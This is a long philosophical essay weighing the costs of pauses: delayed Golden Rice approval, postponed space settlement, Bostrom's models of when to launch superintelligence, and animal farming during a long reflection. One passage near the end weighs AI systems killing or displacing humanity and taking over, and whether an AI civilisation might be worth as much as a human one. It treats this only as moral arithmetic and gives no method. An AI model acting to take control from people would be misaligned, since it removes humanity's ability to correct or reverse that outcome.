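The estimate assumes that India could have introduced Golden Rice in 2002. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, argue that breeding took much longer. The seeds that reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in January 2001 were a type common in the United States, so breeders had to cross the new genes into varieties that grow well in Asia. By 2008 they were testing nine different insertions of the genes. From 2011 to 2013 they ran field trials of the most promising one, but even the best plants yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the new genes. In 2016 Stone and Glover expected the crop to need at least several more years. The rice that the Philippines approved in 2021 contained a different insertion from the one in those trials.

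If breeders had not finished developing Golden Rice, officials' failure to approve it does not show what they feared. The loss of 1.4 million disability-adjusted life years covers 2002 to 2012, and if no country had a suitable variety to plant in those years, opposition might explain very little of the loss.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators assess each insertion separately, so breeders choose one and cross it gradually into local varieties. Without that rule, they could have put the genes into many varieties at once and kept the best plants. This is a plausible reason to blame regulation for some of the breeding time, but the 2002 date still rests on experts' expectations, and nobody knows how long the yield problem would have lasted under looser rules. For each year of the decade that breeding would have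 taken anyway, the undiscounted loss falls by about 204,000 DALYs. If the crop could have been ready in 2008, the loss is about 800,000 DALYs. The original figure is best read as an estimate of what India lost by not having the rice, whatever the reason.

The later delay in the Philippines is easier to attribute. By 2017 PhilRice had a version it wanted to release, but approval took more than four years, partly because of field trials, and the court revoked the permit less than three years later.

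### Supplements, diets and doubts about the rice

Critics also argue that poor children can get vitamin A in other ways. Stone and Glover report that the Philippine government handed out supplements, taught people about nutrition and required companies to add vitamin A to common foods. The share of children with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40.1 per cent in 2003 to 15.2 per cent in 2008, without any Golden Rice. The rice institute accepted that these programmes worked but thought they might miss children in hard-to-reach places.

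Wesseler and Zilberman agree that nobody would need Golden Rice if affordable alternatives existed everywhere, but they point out that deficiency is still common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa even though supplements have been available for many years. Earlier research estimated that the rice would cost $3.10 to $19.40 per DALY saved in India, much less than the alternatives. However, Wesseler and Zilberman's calculation holds the burden of disease constant for the whole decade. If supplements would have reached some of the same children, the rice would have added less and the loss from delay would be smaller.

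It is also unclear how much the rice would have helped the children who needed it most. The body needs fat to absorb beta-carotene, and very poor children often eat little fat. Stone and Glover note that researchers had tested the rice only on well-nourished people, and that a journal retracted one widely cited trial in 2015 over breaches of ethical procedure. Beta-carotene may also break down in storage. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020), in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory*, add that many families at risk don't grow rice or are unlikely to adopt the Golden Rice varieties.

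As with drilling for oil, the government could settle some of these doubts only by acting on a small scale, in this case by growing the rice and seeing who plants it, who eats it and whether their health improves. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2016, when it dismissed the earlier eggplant case and warned that a ruling would hold up further research. But the 2024 ban covers testing Golden Rice as well as selling it, according to the Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs*. The ban therefore prolongs the delay and prevents much of the learning that could justify waiting.

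### Who lost by waiting

The loss, whatever its size, fell mainly on young children in poor families who live mostly on rice. Opponents feared that genes might spread into other crops, or that Golden Rice might open the way for more engineered plants. These effects would have been scattered over many farms and years, and nobody could say how likely they were.

The pause therefore suited people who care most about keeping ecosystems and farming traditions intact. By their standards, each year of delay lost almost nothing, so they could wait indefinitely. If the rice would have worked, the delay was bad on the total view, person-affecting views and suffering-focused views, since all of them count the blindness and death of living children as a serious loss. The strong precautionary principle made this imbalance worse because it required proof of safety only from those who wanted to plant.

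The side people took is not always a reliable guide to their moral views, though. The petitioners included an alliance for children's welfare. Greenpeace had argued in 2012 that Golden Rice could make malnutrition worse, and someone who believed that could oppose the crop for the children's sake.

This was also a dispute about one crop, and nobody designed the delay as a period of reflection. The losses from a pause lasting centuries could be smaller or larger than this case suggests. The yearly loss may shrink as people find other remedies, as it did when deficiency in the Philippines fell by more than half in five years, so multiplying an early year's loss by the length of the pause could exaggerate the total. But a national ban leaves other countries free to try what it forbids. ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* notes that regulators in Australia and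 New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared Golden Rice as food. The Philippines could have learned from any country willing to plant it, whereas a pause agreed by the whole world would leave no country to learn from.

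## Postponing the settlement of space

MacAskill and Ord proposed the long reflection mainly with the settlement of space in mind. Unlike the delay of Golden Rice, a pause on settling other stars leaves no child malnourished, and an empty planet will still be there in a thousand years. Defenders of the pause think we would lose almost nothing by waiting. They are right on some moral views, but on others the loss would be very large.

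### Lives lost to delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. Stars are already giving off energy that could support people if anyone were there to use it. He counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that ten billion people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. If each person lives for a century, a century of delay means the loss of 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion every second. If minds could run on computers, he estimated the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

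Bostrom argued that the total view favours reducing existential risk over settling space quickly, even though it counts these lives in full if they would be worth living. Delay loses some of the lives, but extinction would lose all of them. If a settled civilisation lasted a billion years, one percentage point of extra extinction risk would lose as many lives in expectation as ten million years of delay. Since galaxies last for many billions of years, he concluded that a believer in the total view should accept a delay of over ten million years if it cut existential risk by a single percentage point.

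Other writers have since used his title to mean something different. The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they usually mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, not the loss from a late one. The case for a pause rests on comparing those two losses.

### Galaxies out of reach

The universe is expanding faster and faster, so every year some distant galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth, even light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how fast this happens. The region that humanity can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

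3 × 1/(16.5 billion) = 1/(5.5 billion)

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. The first two rows below are multiples of his yearly figure, and the other rows give his own figures.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 5 years | one billionth |
| 10,000 years | two millionths |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
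| 10 billion years | 80% |

Ord had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that such a slow loss gives no reason for "a grand strategy of haste". He thinks the share of galaxies lost matters, not the number. But even on Bostrom's lower estimate, a 10,000-year pause would mean 10²⁵ fewer lives in our own supercluster alone. A believer in the total view can accept that loss only because she expects the pause to improve everything that comes after it, so if the deliberators learn nothing, the pause is a net loss on her view.

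However, Ord points out that an improvement of only one part in 5 billion in the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch or the quality of what people build would make up for a year's delay. The volume that ships can reach depends on the cube of their speed, so going from 50 to 51 per cent of the speed of light would put about 6 per cent more galaxies within reach, enough to make up for roughly 300 million years of delay. Settlers who left early could also go on improving their ships, so not all of this gain would come from waiting.

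These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown energy behind the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart, and a civilisation that waited might run out of time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on how many galaxies people could reach. Measurements fit the assumption to within about 10 per cent, but Ord says they do not yet exclude the alternatives.

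A late start may also shorten the time people have to enjoy the galaxies they reach. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats a delay as moving the whole future to a later date. If something outside human control fixes the end, such as the stars burning out, the delay replaces some of the best years with more years like the present. A 10,000-year delay would then lose up to 1 per cent of a future lasting a million years, and up to ten millionths of one lasting a billion. If the end moves too, people still get all of those years, only later. Ord says in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that we know very little about whether the end would move. The loss of time is smaller than the loss of galaxies only if the end moves or the settled future lasts more than five billion years.

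### Settling under the wrong theory

Acting on a wrong moral theory could lose far more value than starting late. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, it would forfeit most of the value that people could otherwise achieve. If only pleasure matters, but settlers fill the galaxies with beings whose desires are satisfied and who feel very little, nearly all the possible value would be lost. Some mistakes would be even worse. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, and subtracts value if its welfare is below it. If the threshold is 5, a universe full of lives with welfare of +1 is very good on the total view, but each life counts as −4 on the critical-level view.

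Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses a simple model to show how one mistake could do so much damage. The model treats the value of the future as the product of five scores, each falling at random between 0 and 1, for such things as the treatment of digital minds and the variety among lives. The average score is 1/2, but the average value of the future is 1/32. A civilisation that scores 1 on four things and 0.1 on the fifth achieves a tenth of the possible value.

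The result depends on multiplying the scores. If they were added instead, that civilisation would get 82 per cent. Forethought concedes that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, because it implies that a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than being certain of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

Mistakes in space would also be hard to correct. Forethought expects the first waves of settlement to claim essentially all the resources humanity will ever have, and thinks AI-driven growth could bring those waves within years or decades. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a tiny number of people could own most of those resources. *The most important thing we'll ever do* makes a similar case and warns that settlers could permanently spread their moral errors across the universe.

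The argument is most convincing when it assumes less than these writers do. In the inequality used earlier, let V, the value of having the right view guide the choice, equal 1, the value of the whole reachable future. The loss from a 10,000-year pause, L × T, is then two millionths. If the right view has a 0.3 chance of guiding the choice now, the pause is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance above 0.300002. This doesn't require believing that most futures are nearly worthless or that philosophers are especially reliable. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that it doesn't require believing in objective moral truth either, since careful thought can improve a decision without it.

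The essay also has a reply for people who doubt that reflection helps. If more reflection would not improve big decisions, they should probably want less than we have now, because we are unlikely to have hit on exactly the right amount. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects reflection altogether, but someone else could think that the first ten years of it would help a great deal and the last thousand hardly at all.

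Because a year's delay loses so little on the total view, the argument also supports waiting for a very long time. Suppose the chance of choosing wrongly starts at 0.7 and halves every thousand years. After 10,000 years it is below one in a thousand, but each further year still reduces it by more than one part in 5 billion, which is enough to justify waiting on the total view. A believer in that view would therefore wait until about year 21,000. Everyone else would have to wait with her, including people for whom those 11,000 extra years are a serious loss.

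If AI could do a thousand years' worth of reflection in a few years, as the essay claims, most of this conflict would disappear. A five-year pause would mean losing about fifteen galaxies. Shortening the pause makes little difference on the total view, on which the longer pause would be acceptable anyway, but it matters a great deal on views that measure the loss in years rather than galaxies.

### What else could go wrong while people wait

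One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects that humanity might die out before it finishes reflecting. On the total view, this is a much bigger worry than losing galaxies to the expansion of the universe. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year adds up to 1 per cent over 10,000 years, which is 5,000 times the loss from expansion. That yearly chance is plausible, since a typical species lasts about a million years. Only the extra risk from staying at home counts against the pause. There may be some, because a disaster on one planet can't kill people who live around many stars.

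The plan puts safety first, and the galaxies lost to delay would outweigh the extra risk only if that risk were below about one in 5 billion a year. Any lasting harm from the pause itself belongs in the same calculation. A 1 per cent chance that the institution enforcing the pause would become a permanent tyranny and ruin the future would be as bad as 50 million years of delay.

A small change in influence also outweighs the delay. If a believer in the total view expects deliberation to lower her view's chance of guiding the choice from 0.3 to 0.29, she expects to lose 5,000 times as much from that drop as from the delay. The length of the pause therefore hardly matters to her, and whether the pause favours her view depends almost entirely on how deliberation changes that chance.

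The same reader suggests reflecting while expanding. He says long chains of reasoning can go wrong at any step, and people find their mistakes by trying things out. Aldred also thinks humanity should perhaps start expanding before it finishes reflecting, though he found almost nothing written about how institutions would cope when their members are light-years apart. If people on Earth asked settlers a thousand light-years away a question, they would wait two thousand years for the answer. Trials close to home would teach people something and be much easier to stop.

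### Counting later years for less

Bostrom's argument depends on a view that adds up welfare without giving it less weight because many other people exist or because it comes later. He thought the conclusion would survive some discounting of the future. That is reasonable for the delays of years or decades he was considering, but not for a delay of 10,000 years.

The table shows how much of the settled future's value a pause costs at different yearly discount rates, chosen for illustration.

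| Discount rate | 5-year pause | 100-year pause | 10,000-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (lost galaxies only) | one billionth | one fifty-millionth | two millionths |
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | practically all |

Suppose reflection would raise the chance of a good choice from 0.3 to 0.4. Someone who discounts the future at 1 per cent a year should then accept a pause of at most 29 years, while someone who doesn't discount could accept more than a billion. At the 9 per cent rate that economists used for Hells Canyon, eight years of delay would halve the value of whatever people did in space. A person who discounts like this also cares very little about other galaxies, since ships would take millions of years to reach them, so her loss from a pause is mostly in settlements near the sun.

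Most moral philosophers, including Ord, reject discounting of this kind. Economists discount money partly because later generations will probably be richer, but that is no reason to discount welfare itself. People may prefer their own treats sooner, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when other people benefit. Ord does accept that the future is worth less if humanity may not be there to enjoy it. A steady risk of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate, so the last three rows of the table also show how much value is lost by pausing if the extra yearly risk equals the discount rate.

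### When galaxies are the wrong measure

Some people think that a hundred billion happy, free people on and around Earth would already be close to the best possible future. They have no use for 20 billion galaxies, so the share that becomes unreachable during a pause doesn't measure what they would lose. In their view, almost nothing is lost if people live that well during the pause. But if life on Earth is cramped or dangerous and settling space would relieve it, people lose years of better life, and the galaxies still within reach don't make up for that.

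Ord also says that his way of adding up value leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. Someone who believes that nobody may stop willing settlers from leaving will think a 10,000-year pause is wrong the whole time, however well the future turns out.

### People alive today

Bostrom considered person-affecting views separately. If none of the six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically take priority over them. These people would lose very little from a pause on settlement, except perhaps a refuge.

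But Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance to living people surviving that long, perhaps because doctors learn to stop ageing. If those who did lived for a billion years, a 1 per cent chance of surviving would be worth ten million years on average, compared with the 40 years people can otherwise expect. This assumes the later years are worth as much as the early ones. Bostrom admits extra wealth does little for someone like Bill Gates, but argues that longer lives and greater mental powers might be different. If he is right, someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

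So a 10,000-year pause could deprive people alive today of everything they might have gained from space. But they might lose very little if doctors learn to stop ageing during the pause, because they could then live to see it end. Ord's plan would let medical research continue. However, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicts that superintelligent AI will make such medicine possible, and delaying that AI would be much worse for people alive today than delaying space settlement.

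### People who want space left empty

Forethought notes that on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, any large-scale settlement of space might be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a nature preserve for ever. People with these views get what they want for as long as the pause lasts, so their yearly delay loss is negative. Those who care most about suffering, however, also have to consider what happens on Earth in the meantime.

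Someone who doesn't want a preserve can still reach a view close to this position. Forethought describes a view on which good things can add only a limited amount of value, while bad things count separately. If one flourishing star system already provides more than half of that limit, settling 10²² more would add little. But if even one part in 10²² of the settled universe went badly, the harm could cancel more than half of all the good.

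By itself, though, the pause gives opponents of settlement very little. If settlers leave after 10,000 years, the pause will have kept about 30,000 galaxies permanently empty and delayed the settlement of the rest. For an opponent who cares equally about every galaxy and every year, this gain is as small as the loss is on the total view.

Opponents of settlement gain much more from having the world decide together. Suppose a hundred groups could each launch ships, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to. Without a pause, the chance that all of them stay at home is 0.6 per cent. A worldwide deliberation replaces the hundred separate decisions with a single one, which opponents have a much better chance of winning.

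Their chances also depend on how the pause ends. If it continues until a large majority agrees to settle space, a minority can keep extending it. A believer in the total view loses so little from each extension that she has hardly any reason to fight it, but if the extensions never stop, she loses every galaxy outside our own small group.

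## Delaying superintelligence while people alive today die

Bostrom argued in 2003 that the total view could justify millions of years of delay. In his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks how long we should delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if only people who already exist count. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to invent medicine that could save most people from disease and old age. If it does, everyone who dies during a pause misses it, and nobody can compensate them later.

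Bostrom was replying to people who want AI development to stop, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom thinks they would still want people to build superintelligence after a very long delay. Others argue that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium.

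### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

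Let x be the risk of failure. People can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one, so a launch lengthens their lives on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so launching increases life expectancy if x, the risk of annihilation, is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares launching to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease accepts because the disease will otherwise kill him.

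The threshold is so high because the model assumes superintelligence would give people so many extra years of life. If it gave them only 20, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when it is safer, which most people would want to consider.

### How long to wait

The second model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds the option of delaying the launch. In this model, the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed proportion every year as researchers make the system safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.

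Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces it to 45 per cent, so the chance of success rises from 50 to 55 per cent. That improves everyone's prospects by a tenth, in return for a 2.5 per cent chance of dying first, so the year is well worth waiting. Later years bring smaller improvements, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

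(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105, the continuous equivalent of 10 per cent a year). The result is 0.19, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall from 50 per cent to that level. So people who wait as long as is optimal in the model still face a nearly one in five chance that everyone dies.

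The wait is shorter when safety improves very quickly or very slowly. If the risk starts at the same 50 per cent and falls by 90 per cent a year, people should wait 1.7 years, because researchers soon finish most of the work. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The table shows how long it is best to wait for three combinations of starting risk and yearly progress. The last column, calculated from his formulas, shows the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching.

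| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | Highest risk for "now" over "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 44% |
| With life twice as good after a launch | none | 6.7 years | none | 72% |
| With diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

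Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the gain lies far in the future. Without discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. At 3 per cent a year they are worth less than twice as much, so people have less reason to risk the years they already expect. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies only to someone who values the distant years of her life as much as the next one.

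A better quality of life after a launch shortens the wait, because people lose more by reaching the good years late. If life after a launch were ten times as good instead of twice, the wait would fall from 6.7 years to 4.1. But even an infinitely good life would justify waiting 3.6 years, because people would still want to improve their chances of getting it. Discounting can also shorten the wait when life after a launch is better than life now. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 if later life is twice as good, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 if later life is no better.

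Finally, ten extra years may matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would live 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Allowing for this makes people more cautious and lengthens the wait again, though they would still launch at a risk of about 21 per cent in the middle case.

Bostrom says these changes don't overturn his basic result that the best delays are usually modest. This is fair when safety improves by 10 per cent a year. When it improves by only 1 per cent, the best delay goes from nothing to 29 years and back to nothing, depending on how people value the later parts of their lives.

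### A short pause once the system exists

In these models safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after researchers build a system capable of superintelligence and before anyone deploys it widely. They can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his example, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about the first four months and 25 per cent for the next year. After that it falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and then by 2 per cent a year.

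It usually makes sense to pause while safety is improving quickly. In the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pause lasts between 3.6 months and 4.1 years if the starting risk is 50 per cent. If people can also choose how fast to build the system, they should often build it quickly and then pause, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, building it would otherwise take five years, with safety improving by 5 per cent a year. The best plan there is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 26 per cent.

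A pause like this would be much too short for a long reflection. It would end when further safety work was no longer worth the deaths during the delay, whether or not anyone had worked out what is valuable.

Tests that reveal how dangerous the system is can make the pause longer or shorter. If the system already exists and safety later improves by 5 per cent a year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5. If safety later improves by 10 per cent a year, testing shortens it from 6.3 years to 4.2. Testing can shorten the wait because people can launch early if the results are good, instead of waiting long enough to guard against the worst cases. In the canyon example, the prospect of learning was always a reason to wait, but here it can be a reason to wait less.

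The best pause could be much longer if doctors learned to stop ageing without superintelligence. In the first of the eight scenarios, at 50 per cent risk, it would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system existed. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it would be almost 15 years. People who want a long pause therefore have good reason to support medical research first.

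### Who can afford to wait

Everyone in these models has the same average prospects, although real people's prospects differ. The next table applies the second model's formula to people with different life expectancies, again with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 10 | 4 months |
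| 40 | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 12.7 years |

Someone with ten years left to live would probably die during a pause of the length that suits the average person. Two people can therefore agree about ethics, the danger of AI and the speed of safety research, and still want pauses of different lengths because one of them is ill.

People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people should. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

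Many people think governments should give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this shortens the best delay further, because the worst off are mostly people who may not survive a long delay. But the result depends on who counts as worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. The young then count as worse off than the old, because they have not yet had their seventy years. Since a failed launch could take those years away, the best delay becomes much longer.

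Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show whether their claim to more life is as strong as a child's.

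The people in charge of a pause may also differ from the people who lose most from it. Bostrom suggests that if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they might prefer to wait for decades. By then, a new group of healthy people may have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait.

At current rates, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. Like the death of the patient in the clinic without power, these deaths would be irreversible even if humanity kept all its options. Bostrom's models measure both these deaths and extinction in years of life lost by people who already exist.

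But his models also exaggerate it. A toll of 170,000 a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population, compared with the 2.5 per cent used in the models. Forty years is a reasonable average for remaining life, but most people are young, so most of their deaths are decades away. With the current death rate in the formula, the best wait at 50 per cent risk rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The true answer is between the two, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. That is still short compared with centuries of reflection.

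### What the models leave out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. He also complained that the paper's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate.

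Bostrom replied that this was not the stance he "would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for family gives reasons both for and against delay. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

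Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the paper's moral perspective "deeply sociopathic". He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of living for ever. He also thought the choice of moral view settled the answer in advance, and that the paper often states its conclusions without adding that they hold only on that view. He was sure politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, although on the view in Bostrom's models hardly anything would be lost.

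It is less clear how much people care about later generations in practice. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But a person can care more about her mother than about the next thousand years and still refuse to risk those years for her mother's sake. Even a little concern for later generations could make the best delay considerably longer, because there may be so many of them.

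In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's disclaimer a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Haggstrom is a Swedish mathematician who says that few people have influenced his thinking about AI as much as Bostrom. He was 58 when he wrote this, so on Bostrom's account he should want an earlier launch than most people do, but he does not. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

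Haggstrom is most troubled that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, which is true but doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand. But requiring a majority favours some people over others, because it might protect the young from a gamble they never accepted while stopping a dying minority from taking their only chance.

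The calculation also treats very different disasters as equal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes in a footnote that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 in every 100 people and let the other three live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years, so it would pass the first model's test. One commenter thought almost everyone would find this horrible. He added that anyone who cares at all about later generations should consider a 97 per cent chance of extinction even worse, because the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the first model shows only when average life expectancy rises and doesn't imply that the risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people to benefit others may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead.

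Finally, death is the worst outcome the models allow. Another commenter feared that superintelligence would instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. If one failure in ten kept everyone alive for 1,400 years in misery as bad as a good life is good, the highest acceptable risk in the first model would fall from 97 to 88 per cent. Someone with a suffering-focused view who gives misery ten times the weight would put it at 49 per cent. Such a person has urgent reasons to end the suffering a pause would prolong, but also more reason to fear ending the pause too early.

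### Whether the usual case for delay is utilitarian

On the total view, a ten-year delay loses about two billionths of the reachable future, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future justifies the delay. Many effective altruists regard this as the utilitarian case for delaying AI.

One argument from within the same movement is that this case is not strictly utilitarian. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could build their own civilisation, perhaps one full of conscious beings with good lives. A utilitarian should count their welfare as much as ours. To claim that nearly all future value would be lost, she needs a further premise, such as that AIs would not be conscious or would create less welfare than people. Without one, the case for delay seems to depend on a preference for the human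 species. The remaining harm would fall on people alive today, who might do better with an early launch if the risk is fairly low.

This is right about the missing premise, but on the total view a very weak premise is enough. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth a fraction a of a human one, and a ten-year delay lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point. As a share of the value of a human civilisation, the delay gains 0.01 × (1 − a) and loses two billionths, so it is worthwhile if a is below 0.9999998. Someone who expects an AI civilisation to be even 1 per cent worse on average should therefore favour the delay.

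She may have no idea whether an AI civilisation would be worse or better than a human one. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much, so that on average the two are worth the same. If people stay in control, they can study the question and hand over to AIs if that turns out to be better. The expected value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, compared with 1 if AIs take over now, since they might never give control back. This reason for delay doesn't favour humans as such, but it assumes that people would step aside if they learned that AIs would make better use of the universe. If they would refuse, staying in control is worth only 1, the same as a takeover, and the total view no longer gives any reason to wait.

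## A century of deliberation while animals are farmed

Bostrom's models of delay include the roughly 62 million human deaths each year but leave out animals. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), or about 1,400 for every human death. The central suffering-focused objection to reflecting first is that if humanity deliberates for a century while farming as it does now, trillions of animals will suffer, and no conclusion it reaches can undo that suffering.

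### How many animals a century would involve

Most of the land animals slaughtered for meat are chickens. The total number slaughtered rose by about 1.85 per cent between 2023 and 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population. According to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, the total comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and leaves out deaths before slaughter, such as those of the male chicks that egg producers kill.

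The same organisation reports fish only by weight, so researchers have to estimate the numbers from typical body weights. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually from 1990 to 2019*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. That was nine times as many as in 1990. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019*, Mood and Brooke (2024) put the 2019 wild catch at between 980 billion and 1.9 trillion fish, excluding illegal catches and fish that crews discard at sea.

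The table multiplies these yearly figures by a century on three simple assumptions. All the numbers are in trillions.

| What happens during the century | Land animals | Farmed fish | Wild-caught fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing continues at the latest yearly rate | 8.8 | 7.8–17 | 98–190 |
| Killing falls steadily to zero | 4.4 | 3.9–8.6 | 49–95 |
| Killing stops after 20 years | 1.8 | 1.6–3.4 | 20–38 |

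If the slaughter of land animals instead kept growing by 1.85 per cent a year, the century's total would be about 25 trillion. That is probably too high, because the long-run trend is towards slower growth.

But the number of deaths is a poor measure of suffering. Mood and Brooke cite a rule that the size of a welfare problem depends on its severity, its duration and the number of animals affected. A wild fish lives freely until it is caught, then usually dies without being stunned. A chicken raised for meat may spend its whole life, about six weeks, in a crowded shed. So the wild catch, by far the largest number in the table, does not necessarily represent the most suffering. For farmed land animals, we can count years lived instead of deaths. About 24 billion were alive at any one time in 2007, and a century of farming at that level would amount to 2.4 trillion animal-years.

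The pause would be responsible for only part of this suffering, because people would go on farming animals for some time without it. The delay loss is the additional suffering that occurs because humanity paused. If animal farming would otherwise end in 2060 but the pause delayed that until 2080, the delay loss would be the suffering of about 1.8 trillion land animals over twenty years. If deliberation instead persuaded people to close the farms in 2050, the delay loss would be negative. The full century of farming is therefore an upper limit, reached only if people would have ended farming at once without the pause.

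### Animals in the wild

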